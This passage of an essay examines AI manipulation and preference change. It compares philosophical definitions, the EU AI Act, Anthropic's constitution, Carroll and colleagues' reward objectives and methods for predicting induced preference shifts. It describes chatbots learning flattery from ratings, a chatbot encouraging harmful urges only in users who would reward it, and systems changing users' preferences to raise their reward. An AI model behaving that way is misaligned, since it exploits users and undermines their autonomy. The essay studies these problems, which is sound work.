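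This account explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, people's ability to direct their own lives. People can resist an influence or choose to go along with it only if they notice it. Susser and colleagues regard the harm to autonomy as deeper than any financial loss. Franklin and colleagues describe a similar worry about preferences, that people who acquire a taste through subliminal influence can't correctly understand why they have it.

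But some manipulation seems to happen in the open. When a companion app tries to make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye, the user can usually tell what the reply is for. Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden can respond that an influence people can see is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. But neither word fits a user who stays another minute out of guilt, because the app gave them no good reason to stay and they could have closed it at any time.

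Another response is that only the purpose has to be hidden. In their 2026 experiment, Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective that the person doesn't know about. A companion app's user may notice that the app is making them feel guilty but not know that the company earns more when people stay longer. This version covers more cases, but not all. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, and many people would still call the nagging manipulative.

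### Influence that doesn't engage reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Hidden influence often fails this test, but open influence can fail it too.

The definition depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", without which a friend who recommends something in a cheerful voice would be a manipulator. The word also makes manipulation a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is a clear case because it bypasses reflection entirely, while a road sign that warns of deer is clearly not manipulative. Reminders aren't manipulative either, since they give people something to think about.

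Even a true statement can be manipulative on this account. Suppose officials warn people that a certain habit triples their chance of dying from heart disease, when it rises only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein thinks officials who choose the word "triples" to frighten people are being mildly manipulative, though the choice might be justified if it saves enough lives. Many philosophers agree that manipulation can be justified. In the Stanford entry's example, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

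Cass Sunstein thinks the objection to manipulation is strongest when the manipulator acts out of self-interest and succeeds in bypassing the other person's judgment. Both conditions could hold for a feed that keeps people scrolling. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he gave hours spent on social media as an example of what manipulation can now achieve.

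The weakness of this account is that two people can agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about whether the person had enough opportunity to reflect. Sunstein accepts this and argues that identifying manipulation requires judging how much deliberation a decision calls for.

### Influence that produces faulty attitudes

In Noggle's 1996 account, which the Stanford entry summarises, manipulation is an attempt to make someone fall short of the ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Lying is one form of manipulation. A guilt trip is another, because it makes people feel guiltier than they should.

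But people disagree about what counts as ideal. Noggle judges this by the influencer's own view, so a salesperson who sincerely believes that a useless gadget saves lives is not manipulating customers by frightening them into buying it. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) examines this approach, which makes manipulation depend on what the influencer intends. Other philosophers apply an objective standard, under which the salesperson may be manipulating customers. The choice of standard matters for AI because it is unclear whether a chatbot regards any attitude as faulty.

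Nagging is a problem for this account too, since a parent who gives in may have no false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025, Noggle therefore proposed a broader "Mistake Account", which also covers pressure that gets people to act against their better judgment. The parent knows that buying the phone is a bad idea and buys it anyway. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure works this way. The account may also miss part of what is wrong with manipulation, because people who discover they were manipulated often feel that they were violated, not just that they made a mistake.

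### Five cases, three accounts

Applied to the five cases, the accounts give these answers to the question of whether the influence is manipulative:

| Case | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Faulty attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open discount | No | No | No |
| One text message | No | No | No |
| Rewards framed as losses | Depends on what has to be hidden | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Secret sale of driving data | Sign-up yes, sale no | Sign-up yes, sale no | Sign-up yes, sale no |
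| Learned flattery | No, if manipulation needs intent | No, because it needs intent | No by Noggle's standard, yes by an objective one |

The text message is the easiest case to judge. Jin found that drivers mostly didn't think about the danger of holding a phone, and the message drew their attention to it. By Noggle's standard, this brought their attention closer to the ideal. The message also warned of suspension, but a real risk of losing work is a reason to put the phone down, and the company stated it openly.

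The accounts also agree that the discount is not manipulative, though a driver who speeds through a yellow light to keep it may be in more danger than before. Influence can be harmful without being manipulative. Here the insurer told drivers what it wanted and offered them money for it, but measured the wrong thing. A discount can also be so large that drivers can barely refuse it, as may have been true for the young UK driver who would have paid £1,500 more without a black box. These accounts treat that worry as one about coercion, separate from manipulation.

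None of the accounts treats the secret sale of data as manipulation in itself, though it seems worse than anything in the first three cases. When a carmaker sells someone's driving record, the sale can change what insurers charge, but it doesn't affect how the driver makes decisions. If the FTC's allegations are correct, the manipulation happened earlier, on the sign-up screens, which influenced buyers' decisions and gave them a false idea of who would see their driving records.

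If the allegations are true, the sale is still wrong because it misused people's data. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that even manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. Her approach works well in this case, because a driver's claim to control the data explains why the sale is wrong whether or not it changed anyone's decision. An AI company could likewise treat its users badly without manipulating them, for example by selling their conversations.

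### Rewards framed as losses

Delgado and colleagues' trial offered drivers loss-framed rewards of up to $7.15 a week, which relied on people's bias toward avoiding losses. But the researchers were open about the money and about their aim of reducing phone use, a goal many drivers share.

Whether this counts as hidden influence depends on what people need to know. The purpose was visible, so the rewards pass Smith and colleagues' test. But the drivers may not have known that the researchers chose the wording because losses feel worse than gains. The Stanford entry lists framing effects among the influences that the hidden-influence account explains well, since people rarely notice them. On that stricter reading, even a fully honest offer could be manipulative.

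An invented example shows a problem with the faulty-attitudes account too. Suppose using the phone is worth $9 a week to a driver. An ordinary reward of $7.15 won't make the driver stop. But if the driver stands to lose the $7.15 instead, and losses feel one and a half times as large as gains, it feels like about $10.70, and the driver puts the phone away. The driver has given up something worth $9 for $7.15, which looks like a mistake.

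But suppose the driver would also pay $5 a week to lower the risk of crashing but seldom thinks about that risk. Putting the phone away is then worth $12.15, so it was the right decision. The framing led the driver to the right choice for the wrong reason. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose account the Stanford entry also describes, would still call this manipulation if the researchers intended it, though many drivers might not mind.

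If officials use loss framing and tell people how much money they will lose by wasting energy, Sunstein says there is "a good argument" that this isn't manipulative, because people can still work out the overall effect. But Sunstein thinks it reasonable to say that some banks manipulated people when, after a new Federal Reserve rule, they urged customers not to "lose" their expensive overdraft protection.

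Both messages use the same bias, so the definition must distinguish them some other way. Sunstein points to the banks' self-interest, but also holds that manipulating people for their own good is still manipulation. If so, the banks' motives can make their messages worse without making them manipulative. A better explanation may be that the messages differed in what they let people check. The banks' word "protection" drew attention away from the fees, while drivers in the trial could see exactly how much money was at stake.

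Consent also counts in the trial's favor. Sunstein argues that people can make manipulation acceptable by asking for it, as when an alcoholic tells a spouse to use any technique that might help. The drivers had volunteered for a study about reducing distracted driving, so they had accepted the aim but not necessarily this technique. Researchers could easily get consent for the technique too by explaining the bias and letting each driver choose whether the reward is framed as a gain or a loss. A driver who shares the aim, understands the technique and can choose an ordinary reward would have little reason to object. Loss framing can be legitimate influence by that standard, though a bank selling overdraft cover would find the standard much harder to meet.

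The explanation might make the framing less effective, but there may be little to lose, since the trial didn't show that loss framing worked better than an ordinary reward.

### Can a chatbot manipulate people without meaning to?

The learned flattery raises a different problem because it may have no manipulator. Sunstein says manipulation requires someone who intends it, and Susser and colleagues also define it as intentional. If nobody told a chatbot to flatter people, then strictly by these definitions it isn't manipulating them. This result is unwelcome because the flattery can affect a user's judgment in the same way whether or not anyone planned it.

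Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, deal with such cases by separating four dimensions of manipulation:

- **Incentives:** changing people raises the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its actions affect some objective.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
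- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Researchers can look for incentives to influence users by drawing a causal diagram. If one arrow runs from a feed's recommendations to a user's mood and another from mood to later clicks, the feed can raise its reward by changing the user's mood. But an incentive alone doesn't prove manipulation, and a chatbot can manipulate without one by imitating manipulative characters from novels.

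Covertness is hard to measure because people can be unaware of many things: that a system is operating, how it chooses, or how the company trained it. Asking them doesn't solve the problem, because they may not understand the system and the question may prompt them to say they noticed something. Measuring harm requires judging which changes are bad. For example, an organ donation form that signs people up by default relies on their inertia, yet many people consider the result good.

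Three of the dimensions are fairly clear for flattery. Users' ratings create the incentive. Users may notice the compliments, but few will know that other people's ratings produced them. The harm could include the reduced willingness to apologise that Cheng and colleagues measured.

Intent is the hardest to establish. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a test by Ashton, based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A flattering chatbot could have given other answers, and flattery earned it more reward in training. But it may never observe a rating once it is in use. Whether it foresees the effect of a compliment depends on its internal model of the world, if it has one, and researchers can't simply read that off.

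Researchers could instead study behavior, by changing what an action achieves and checking whether the system adapts. Williams and colleagues' chatbot seems to pass a test of this kind, because it systematically encouraged harmful urges only in the users who would reward it for doing so. But it may have learned only which answers tend to succeed after certain phrases from users. A system might also plan with concepts that people don't have, so its planning wouldn't look like an attempt to influence anyone's mind.

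Leaving intent out of the definition is also a problem. During training, a system tries many actions at random, and one of them may happen to mislead somebody. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think a definition that counts this as manipulation would be too lax.

The Stanford entry describes several views on whether software can manipulate people. Some philosophers say that it can do so only in a loose sense, or that its influence is only similar to manipulation. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, meaning influence exerted without regard to whether the method shows people real reasons to do, think or feel something. A related idea is to ask whether the designers took enough care to prevent manipulation.

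Judging how careful the designers were is the most practical of these approaches, because outsiders can check what a company tested without deciding whether its model has intentions. It also lets us hold companies more responsible as knowledge grows. Williams and colleagues' study was only five months old when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o without a specific test for sycophancy. A company that skipped such a test now would have much less excuse.

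People may feel manipulated even when nobody set out to manipulate them. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that chatbots invite people to respond as if someone were behind the words, even when they don't believe the system is conscious. A user who learns that a chatbot's praise came from a training process could therefore feel betrayed. Sunstein treats a justified feeling of this kind as a common sign of manipulation.

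### A law and a company's rule

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Under Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, a company may not sell or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
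- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, which Franklin and colleagues quote, was narrower than the final text. It covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behavior, and only physical or psychological harm. The final text adds manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it can apply when a system has the effect of distorting behavior, even if that was not the aim.

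The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, despite the word "purposefully", the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. A company can therefore violate it if its chatbot learned to manipulate by itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was final, suggests judging purpose by the system's incentives, intent and covertness, which would cover a steady pattern of manipulation but not a random lapse. The paper also cautions against relying too much on covertness, which often accompanies manipulation but is sometimes a misleading sign of it.

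The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to apply the ban. They place lawful persuasion, which works openly and respects people's autonomy, outside it. The guidelines are not binding, but eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* says they are meant to make enforcement consistent across the EU. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025, and the later version dates from July.

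Most of the five cases would be legal under this article. The discount, the text message and the loss-framed rewards are unlikely to cause significant harm, and none of them needs an AI system. GM's sign-up screens may have been deceptive, but they were ordinary screens that people designed. Everyday flattery would usually be too harmless to count. A chatbot that flattered someone into giving up essential medicine could violate the article if it impaired that person's ability to decide.

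Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its general-purpose chatbots, sets a stricter standard. Claude should not flatter people, exploit their psychological weaknesses, or bypass their rational agency, and it should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. These rules combine parts of all three philosophical accounts, and influence can violate them without causing harm.

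The parts can conflict, as with loss framing. A chatbot might help someone cut down on phone use by describing each lapse as a loss. This uses a psychological bias, which the rule on weaknesses seems to forbid, but the chatbot could comfortably explain what it was doing, so it would pass the disclosure test. The EU ban would almost certainly not apply.

The constitution is a training document, not a law, so a user can't rely on it the way a European regulator can rely on Article 5. Some of Anthropic's specialized models also don't fully fit it. The disclosure test works only if the model can tell how it is influencing someone, and a model that learned from ratings to flatter might sincerely describe its praise as honest. Sharma and colleagues' data on Claude can't show how well the new rules work, because the conversations took place in December 2025 and Anthropic published the rules the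 following month.

### What if all influence shapes people?

Some people doubt that legitimate influence can be distinguished from manipulation. Every feed has to put something first, every chatbot has to answer in some tone, and either can change a person who uses it for years. If influence is unavoidable, calling some of it manipulation may seem arbitrary.

Sunstein accepts part of this argument for defaults. An employer has to decide whether workers are in or out of a pension plan until they say otherwise, and inertia keeps many of them wherever they start. As long as the employer hides nothing, choosing one default over the other isn't manipulation. People also tend to opt out of defaults they really dislike, if opting out is easy.

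Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. The Stanford entry gives the example of a man riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He spots a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The crowding doesn't excuse that push. Similarly, a chatbot has to use some tone, but its developers don't have to train it to use whichever tone makes lonely people stay longest.

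Cohen raises a harder version of the objection in a 2025 book, arguing that manipulation has no strict definition and shades into other kinds of influence. On this view, an influence is more manipulative the more it treats someone like a machine to be operated, for instance by exploiting a weakness, being hidden or having effects the person doesn't want. Cohen adds that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms to put each other at ease.

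Cohen may be right that no sharp boundary separates manipulation from legitimate influence, but a rule against manipulation doesn't need one. No exact speed separates safe driving from dangerous driving, yet a speed limit is useful, and driving 90 miles per hour past a school is dangerous whatever the limit is. Sunstein now proposes a legal right against manipulation on similar grounds, with an approximate definition that identifies the forms a government should regulate.

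At the opposite extreme, other researchers count all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation. This definition avoids arguments about which changes are harmful, but it is far too broad. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out, a system that chooses the order of math exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. The definition would also cover a recommender whose user had asked it to get them interested in mathematics.

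The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, people can skip defining manipulation and ask which feature of an influence bothers them and whether that feature is a problem. This works well for AI because a specific complaint is easier to test than a general one. A company may never settle whether its chatbot is manipulative, but it can measure whether the chatbot agrees with people more often when they are upset, and whether it still does so after the company stops training it on user ratings.

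## Which version of a person should judge the change?

People often approve of how they have changed, but the change itself may be why they approve. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks for fast food anyway. The developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with a poor diet, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

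Asking Alice at the end therefore can't settle whether the assistant served her well. Her answer can also depend on when we ask. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a 2026 experiment, found that people's value priorities shifted after they used a language model as a thinking partner, even when the conversation named no values. By the next task, their priorities had moved back toward their earlier positions. People can also be wrong about whether a programme helped them, like the drivers in the AAA Foundation trial who credited a programme that had given them no feedback.

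It may seem safer to side with the earlier Alice, but that can go badly too.

### The poet who hates being a poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it.

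A system that serves Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because at the start he rates a poet's life highly. But living that life makes him stop wanting it, and he then rates each step at −10. After 100 steps that comes to −1,000, none of which counts toward the system's objective. So a system can have an incentive to change someone's preferences even though its objective ignores the new ones.

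People who sacrifice their happiness for a book or a cause usually still think the aim is worth it, and the later Derek doesn't. He once wanted to write poetry even if it made him unhappy, so one could argue that he accepted this, but a friend who kept pushing him to write would be acting on a wish he no longer has.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count. In the table, rₜ(θ) is the score that version θ of the person gives to step t. The person is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θᶠ at the end. P₀ is a probability under the do-nothing baseline, and Σ is a sum over the steps. When outcomes are uncertain, the system uses expected totals.

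| Objective | What the system looks for |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest Σ rₜ(θₜ) |
| Final reward | The highest Σ rₜ(θᶠ) |
| Initial reward | The highest Σ rₜ(θ₀) |
| Natural-shift reward | The highest Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) × rₜ(θ) |
| Constrained real-time reward | The highest Σ rₜ(θₜ) among policies for which P(θ-path) = P₀(θ-path) |
| Myopic reward | The highest rₜ(θₜ) for the current step alone |
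| Privileged reward | The highest Σ rₜ(θ*), where θ* is one version chosen as the right judge |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every reachable version rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and that no other such policy improves on for one version without being worse for another |

**Real-time reward** scores each moment by how the person feels about it at the time. Its weakness is that a system can raise its score by changing the person into someone who gives higher scores, which is how Bob became a conspiracy theorist.

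**Final reward** relies on hindsight. People often understand a degree or a marriage better afterwards, so the last version of them may be the wisest. But earlier versions get no say, and a system with this objective would convert Bob even if it had only one step. Carroll and colleagues liken it to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters score an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. In Derek's case, the best-scoring policy keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that his old ambition returns and he approves of the years he hated.

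**Initial reward** can still give a system reason to tamper with a person's later preferences, as Derek shows, even though those preferences don't count. It can also trap people as they are. If a man starts therapy with a chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage them. Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who enjoys delivering plates of food and has no interest in onions. Doing a task makes the player like it more, so the robot has a reason to stop the player from picking up an onion, since they might come to enjoy it. Relearning the person's preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept the person from changing, they will still want the same things.

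**Natural-shift reward** allows for growth by judging the change from the perspective of the versions a person would have become without the system. But if a man would have kept smoking for another ten years, the version of him that judges the change is still a smoker. Derek would have kept his ambition without the system, so a system with this objective also pushes him into poetry.

**Constrained real-time reward** forbids the system to alter how the person develops, so the system would leave both Bob and Derek alone. The constraint would also rule out a tutor whose students come to love mathematics, and in most of the paper's examples it permits only inaction.

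A system with myopic reward doesn't look ahead, so it can't plan a long campaign to change someone. But it can still use clickbait, which takes only one step. Pushing Derek into poetry also takes only one step, because the ambitious Derek approves at once. Not looking ahead also makes the system less useful.

**Privileged reward** works if the designer picks the right version of the person. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one candidate, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. But nobody can become that person in order to be asked. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that it is better to explain behavior by changes in people's circumstances than by changes in their tastes. If people do have one fixed set of underlying tastes, it would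 be the natural choice for θ*. Carroll and colleagues reply that a system would still have to infer those tastes from biased and inconsistent feedback, and no known method can reliably separate the biases from the preferences. Even a well-chosen θ* could be like the ambitious Derek, whose own wishes lead him to become someone different.

### One driver, two programmes

Suppose an insurer's system can spend two months either coaching a driver or leaving the driver alone. By the end of the first month, coaching changes what the driver wants. Without coaching, the driver's wants stay the same.

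One programme teaches drivers to leave more distance to the car in front. The driver likes it moderately at first and more later:

| Following-distance programme | Score for a month of coaching | Score for a month alone |
|---|---|---|
| Driver before | 6 | 5 |
| Driver after | 9 | 3 |

The other programme penalises late-night trips. The driver enjoys seeing friends late and dislikes the idea, but after a month of staying in comes to prefer quiet evenings:

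| Late-night programme | Score for a month of coaching | Score for a month alone |
|---|---|---|
| Driver before | 2 | 5 |
| Driver after | 9 | 3 |

The totals over two months decide what each objective favors. The pairs of numbers below give coaching first and leaving the driver alone second.

| Objective | Following distance | Late nights |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 6 + 9 = 15 against 10: coach | 2 + 9 = 11 against 10: coach |
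| Final | 18 against 10: coach | 18 against 10: coach |
| Initial | 12 against 10: coach | 4 against 10: leave alone |
| Natural-shift | 12 against 10: coach | 4 against 10: leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Coaching changes the driver: leave alone | Coaching changes the driver: leave alone |
| Myopic (first month) | 6 against 5: coach | 2 against 5: leave alone |
| Privileged, driver before | 12 against 10: coach | 4 against 10: leave alone |
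| Privileged, driver after | 18 against 6: coach | 18 against 6: coach |
| ParetoUD | Both versions prefer coaching: coach | The driver before objects: leave alone |

Seven of the eight objectives allow the following-distance programme, whichever version of the driver privileged reward uses as the judge. The constrained objective blocks it, even though the driver wants it both before and after coaching. For the late-night programme, real-time reward and final reward favor coaching. The result under privileged reward depends on which version of the driver is the judge, and the other five objectives favor leaving the driver alone.

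The late-night result for real-time reward also depends on treating the driver's points before the programme as equal to the driver's points after it. Suppose the driver after the programme is more sparing with points, and gives 4.5 and 1.5 where the table has 9 and 3. This driver still rates coaching three times as highly as being left alone. But coaching now scores only 6.5 under real-time reward and 9 under final reward, while leaving the driver alone scores 10 under both, so both switch to leaving the driver alone. ParetoUD gives the same answer as before, because it compares each version's scores only with that version's other scores.

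### Why unanimity permits so little

The UD in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(do nothing; θ) for every reachable θ,

where EU is the expected total score that version θ gives. A version is reachable if at least one of the system's possible policies could bring it about. Carroll and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a deal should leave no participant wishing they had stayed out of it.

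This standard permits some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, so neither choice is best for every version. But the present Taylor and both future ones agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

A debate about nudges, small changes to how choices are presented, led to a similar rule. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a nudge might pass this test by manipulating people's judgment, and suggested that they should approve of it both before and after. Alice's assistant would pass Paul and Sunstein's test but fail Pettigrew's.

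People who are about to change often disagree with their future selves. Bob and Derek both do, so ParetoUD rules out influencing either of them, which seems right. But it also rules out nudging a tired woman on the couch to exercise if she doesn't want the nudge now, even though she would be glad of it ten minutes later.

Because the rule counts every reachable version of a person, it permits less as a system gains more ways to change people. Suppose the insurer's system could also turn the driver into a street racer by sending taunting messages. Even if it never sends them, the racer still counts. The racer would give a month of coaching 1 and a month alone 5, and can therefore veto the following-distance programme that both real versions of the driver want.

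One fix is to count only the versions of a person that the policy or the baseline would actually produce. This excludes the racer, but it also excludes the Alice who would have objected if someone had told her the facts. If a system kept people ignorant, their informed versions would never judge it.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) criticises ParetoUD because it would probably often recommend inaction in real settings. Doing nothing always meets the standard, since it is as good as itself. ParetoUD prefers a better policy wherever all versions of a person accept one, but with real people there may seldom be such a policy. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and suggest that if a system can't do anything unambiguously good, its designers should consider whether to build it at all. That advice is reasonable for a feed that nobody asked for, but less convincing for a therapy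 chatbot, whose users come because they want to change.

### Sour grapes and leaps in the dark

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster examined what he called adaptive preferences. Like the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour, people can stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing or intending it. The late-night driver may have changed in this way rather than discovered the pleasures of a quiet evening. If so, the driver's 9 is poor evidence that staying in is better.

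Adaptive preferences can also make unanimity unreliable. Someone who has gone without friends for years may no longer want any, and would rate being left alone highly both before and after a programme that tried to help.

But adaptation isn't always a mistake. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended some adaptive preferences, and such preferences are common in ordinary life. A runner who comes to love swimming after her knee gives out hasn't been fooled. We can apply the rough test for gentle braking here too, by ending the penalty and seeing whether the driver goes back to late nights.

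Some choices are harder, because the earlier person can't know enough to judge them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul discusses the decision to have a child. People can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about. The parents they ask for advice have already changed. The later self will know what parenthood is like, but will judge the choice by values that the experience produced.

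Pettigrew's answer is to give weight to past, present and future selves and choose whatever has the highest weighted total. In the late-night case, let w be the weight on the driver before and 1 − w the weight on the driver after. Coaching wins if

4w + 18(1 − w) > 10w + 6(1 − w),

which is true whenever w is below two thirds. With equal weights, coaching scores 11 and leaving the driver alone scores 8.

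This makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose w, and the two drivers would probably choose differently. Paul was not persuaded by the proposal. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant step forward but worry that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision could keep abandoning earlier plans.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the idea to AI assistants. An assistant that learns only from someone's history gives weight only to their past selves. The paper suggests that quickly updating the assistant's model of the user could partly prevent it from locking in old values. That would help a driver who has come to hate a programme, but not Alice, because the assistant would update to her new taste for fast food as soon as it had created that taste.

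### Can a good process settle what outcomes can't?

Carroll and colleagues argue that numbers alone can't decide every case. The tired woman, Diana, has the same scores as Bob, and the system has the same options. Yet many people would want the personal trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the feed to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike. If they really differ, the rule will get at least one of them wrong, and the difference must lie in something the scores leave out.

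In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate kind nor prevent the legitimate kind. Ammann judges legitimacy by how a change comes about, which largely means how far people direct it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

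By this standard, the late-night driver's scores aren't enough to determine whether the change is legitimate. A driver might suspect that the late nights are more habit than pleasure and choose to try staying in for two months, while remaining free to stop at any point. If that driver ends up preferring quiet evenings, the change is legitimate. It is not legitimate if the insurer quietly adds the penalty to a renewal and makes it expensive to leave, even if the driver ends up equally content. The robot that blocks the player from the onions also does something wrong on this account, even though it doesn't change anyone.

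The reason for a change also matters. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral judgments shifted over time, argues that an AI system should follow some shifts and ignore others. The system should follow people's later answers if they reflect better-formed views, but the earlier answers are a better guide if people have merely stopped considering all the information in front of them.

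A good process can still end badly. Derek could choose poetry freely, with an honest assistant and plenty of time to think, and still be miserable. His ability to stop protects him, so the freedom to leave may matter more than the quality of the original decision. But that freedom protects only people who still want to use it. Bob could close the app at any time, but he no longer wants to once he has become a conspiracy theorist.

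Researchers who try to identify bad changes in practice face the same difficulty. Sharma and colleagues instructed their rating model to distinguish distorted values from legitimate development in real conversations. Signs of distortion include a user who later feels "talked into" a moral position, or who resents having let the chatbot decide. A case counts only if there is explicit evidence that the user connects the regret or the shift to the chatbot. These rules are a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but they will miss anyone whom a chatbot has changed so thoroughly that they are glad of it.

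A further objection is that someone must judge the process too. A system could also change people's preferences about how they are influenced, often called meta-preferences, for example by making someone more relaxed about persuasion before persuading them. The economist David George offers a partial answer. Most changes affect what people want, and fewer affect what they want to want. A smoker's craving can grow while the wish to be rid of it stays the same, so that wish can serve as a fairly stable standard for judging the change. This works for cigarettes, but it is less reassuring for a chatbot that people come to trust over years of conversation, since trust affects what they believe, what they want and how much influence they accept.

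A good process can therefore show that a change is the person's own, but not that it is good for them. Judging the process is enough to condemn what Alice's assistant did if it hid its purpose from her. It isn't enough to decide what an honest assistant should do when Alice, fully informed, asks for a burger.

### Limits in place of a judge

Kanwal and Tran combine outcomes and process. Their system tries to improve the person's well-being over time, which it can only estimate, but it may use only policies that respect five limits:

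- **Inner coherence:** it should not set people's short-term wants too strongly against their goals, their sense of who they are and their deeper values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person at the end should not regret too much of what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should stay within a set distance of how they would have developed under a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences should not be expected to grow.
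- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Alice's case shows why one limit would not be enough. Under reflective endorsement, the final self judges the change, so her change passes easily. Epistemic integrity would rule out soothing her with falsehoods, but perhaps not telling her every day, truthfully, that one burger does little harm. Bounded influence might then catch the slow drift in what she wants.

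The formula for bounded influence has difficulties of its own. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the person's expected preferences under the policy and under the baseline at time t. The limits are

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

Suppose a driver's liking for late nights would stay at 8 out of 10 without a programme, but falls to 7, 6 and 6 over three months with it. The distances are 1, 2 and 2, totalling 5. If B is 5 and δ is 2, the programme just passes. A month later the driver's liking is still 6, but the total reaches 7 and the programme fails. With a fixed B, any lasting change eventually exceeds the limit, however small or welcome it is.

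Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment. The formula also compares averages, so it can miss polarisation. If a feed is equally likely to move someone three points to the left or three points to the right, their expected position stays the same and Δ is zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would fix this.

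The framework leaves the choice of distances, limits and baseline open, and Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their five limits are the only correct ones. They suggest choosing the baseline to suit the setting, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose present path leads to addiction or violence, because a limit on influence would then protect the addiction. Designers would have to decide which changes count as improvements, and the framework is meant to make them state that decision openly.

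## How can unwanted influence be detected and reduced?

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a new recommender would change its users before a company releases it, since after release the company can only detect changes that have already happened. The prediction uses records of how people responded to earlier recommenders. If the predicted change looks bad, the company can train the new system to avoid it.

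### Simulating users before release

The method represents a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item the user picks as another list, xₜ. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to that user, uₜ·xₜ. For example, someone whose preferences are 3 for cooking and 1 for politics gets a value of 1 from a purely political post. If a feed changes those preferences to 1 for cooking and 3 for politics, the same post has a value of 3.

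The company estimates these preferences from its records of what it showed people and what they chose. The method has four steps:

1. It trains a neural network on past records. The network estimates a user's preferences from their history, and an assumed formula, called a choice model, turns the estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick next. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match people's real choices.
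2. It simulates the new recommender. The recommender offers items, the network predicts the choice, and that choice becomes part of the simulated user's history. Repeating this shows where the user's preferences would go.
3. It compares the result with "safe shifts", which are ways of developing that the designers trust. The paper uses two: keeping one's initial preferences, and developing as one would with a feed that shows items at random.
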